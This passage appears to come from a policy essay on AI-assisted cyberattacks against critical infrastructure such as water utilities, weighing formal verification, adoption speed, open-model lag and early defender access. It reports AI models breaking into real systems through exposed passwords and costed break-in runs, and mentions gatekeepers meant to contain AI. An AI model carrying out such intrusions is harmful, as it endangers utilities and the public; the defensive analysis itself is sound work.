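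The disagreement over infrastructure is smaller than it first appears. Dickson recommends verifying the code of important systems such as power plants and water treatment facilities, as long as nobody treats this as proof that the whole plant is safe. Proving that a pump controller can't suffer a buffer overflow requires a model of the processor but not of the town's water use.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing tool Hypothesis, supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that AI models themselves are far too large to verify, and that hand-specified software can't match them at the tasks they do best. People will therefore keep building general AI systems, even if their other software is verified. A verified valve controller would keep out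 an AI that tried to break in, but it would still accept commands from one that the water company had authorized to operate the valve.

ARIA, a British public research funder, started its Safeguarded AI program in the hope that countries would agree to deploy powerful AI only behind mathematically checked "gatekeepers." Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* that such an agreement now looks less likely to come in time. By May 2026, the program was instead trying to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It runs until the end of 2027, which is enough time to produce tools and demonstrations but probably not to get them widely used.

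### Attackers may be slow too

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that powerful technologies, including AI, change the world slowly because people and organizations take time to adapt. This suggests a long delay before verified software is widely used. But criminal groups are also organizations, so they may need time to learn new tools as well.

For most of 2026 the evidence fit this view. Software makers issued patches at record rates after an international warning in June, but Martin reported in September that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that, as of November 3, the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month without a matching increase in exploitation.

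Three weeks later, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen AI-assisted attacks rise since September. Attackers were combining freely available hacking software with cheap open models, or with closed models bought through illegal resellers. The two reports are compatible because the NCSC said these attackers were exploiting old weaknesses rather than newly discovered flaws. If open models such as Kimi K3 contributed to the rise, some attackers adopted them within a couple of months.

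Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers. He quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that all offensive problems are technical. An attacker who finds a better tool can use it the same day, while a plant engineer may first need a budget, the supplier's approval and a scheduled shutdown.

Even equally slow adoption would favor the attackers. If 1,000 criminal groups and 1,000 water companies both adopt new tools along the slow curve, then after two years about 30 groups can use AI to attack and about 970 companies are unprotected. If breaking into a network costs $168, as in GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, one attempt on each unprotected company would cost about $163,000 in total. Slow adoption by attackers delays the worst period, but the 30 early adopters could still threaten all of the unprotected companies.

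### Delaying the attackers or helping the defenders

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a dangerous capability first appears and when it becomes widely available. Toner argues that governments should use this time to prepare, because they can't permanently stop a capability from spreading. AISI similarly describes the gap between closed and open models as "preparation time" for defenders.

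The head start is short. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released during most of 2025, but only 4 to 7 months in July 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a slightly longer figure for a newer model, GLM-5.3, based on different tests. Even a short lag can mean a large difference in ability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* cites AISI's estimate that the length of cyber tasks AI can reliably complete doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind can handle tasks only about a third to a half as long.

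Governments might try to lengthen the head start by persuading companies to withhold their most capable open models. On the slow curve, adding six months to a two-year head start would raise protection at the end of it from 2.9% to 3.6%, which hardly justifies the effort. On the fast curve, going from no head start to six months would raise protection from 5% to 19%.

Withholding models also has drawbacks. Open models let organizations keep their data private, including defenders who don't want to send their source code to an outside company. It may also be hard to withhold only the dangerous capabilities. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that attack skills increasingly come as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. A model that is better at programming may therefore also be better at hacking.

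In the model, giving defenders early access has the same effect as delaying attackers, because both increase H. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a version of its AI model for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes plans to expand access for trusted defenders and includes critical infrastructure among the uses. The PHP developers had already benefited from a few weeks of secret preparation.

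However, early access mostly speeds up finding and fixing flaws, and someone still has to install the patches. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes how October's run of serious flaws brought more people into patching the internet, but also cites reports that emergency response teams were under strain. A water company with one part-time security engineer won't install patches faster because researchers find more flaws.

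A buffer of several months is most useful for jobs that take days or weeks, such as installing available patches, disconnecting equipment from the internet where it doesn't need the connection, and putting a gateway in front of old controllers. Replacing the controllers takes too long.

### Which components to protect first

Widely shared components are an obvious place to start, because one proof of a common encryption library or operating-system kernel can serve thousands of products. Reusing proofs this way shortens the production stage but not installation, so it reduces m more than T.

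In the earlier example, ten components have 95% coverage each, and 60% of sites are fully protected. If engineers raise coverage of the most widely shared component to 100%, the protected share of sites rises only to 63% (0.95^9), because an attacker can still use any of the other nine.

Reducing the number of components an attacker can reach helps much more. If a gateway leaves only two of the ten reachable, 0.95^2, or 90%, of sites have no exposed weak point, even with no improvement to the other eight. The best components to verify first are therefore shared ones that an attacker must get past to reach the others, such as the software that reads network messages, checks passwords or isolates programs from one another. These components will also be attractive targets, because a mistake in the specification of a shared gateway would expose every plant that relies on it.

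### Break-ins without a software fault

The model counts a site with verified software as protected, but verification protects only against attacks that depend on a software fault. In most of the summer's incidents, the AI models got into real systems by basic means, such as exposed passwords or access keys. The attacks the NCSC described in November also used familiar weaknesses. Fully verified login software would accept a stolen password, because its specification requires it to let in anyone who enters the right password.

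Suppose 40% of break-ins need a software fault and 95% of sites have verified software that prevents those break-ins. Verification would then stop 38% of all break-ins if attackers didn't change their methods. Many would, since an AI that fails to find a fault can search for a password instead. The 40% is invented, and the true share will vary between industries and over time.

Defenders can remove many of these other weaknesses much sooner than they can replace software. A water company can change a shared password, remove a former contractor's account or unplug a forgotten modem without waiting for a proof, a new product or, in most cases, a shutdown.
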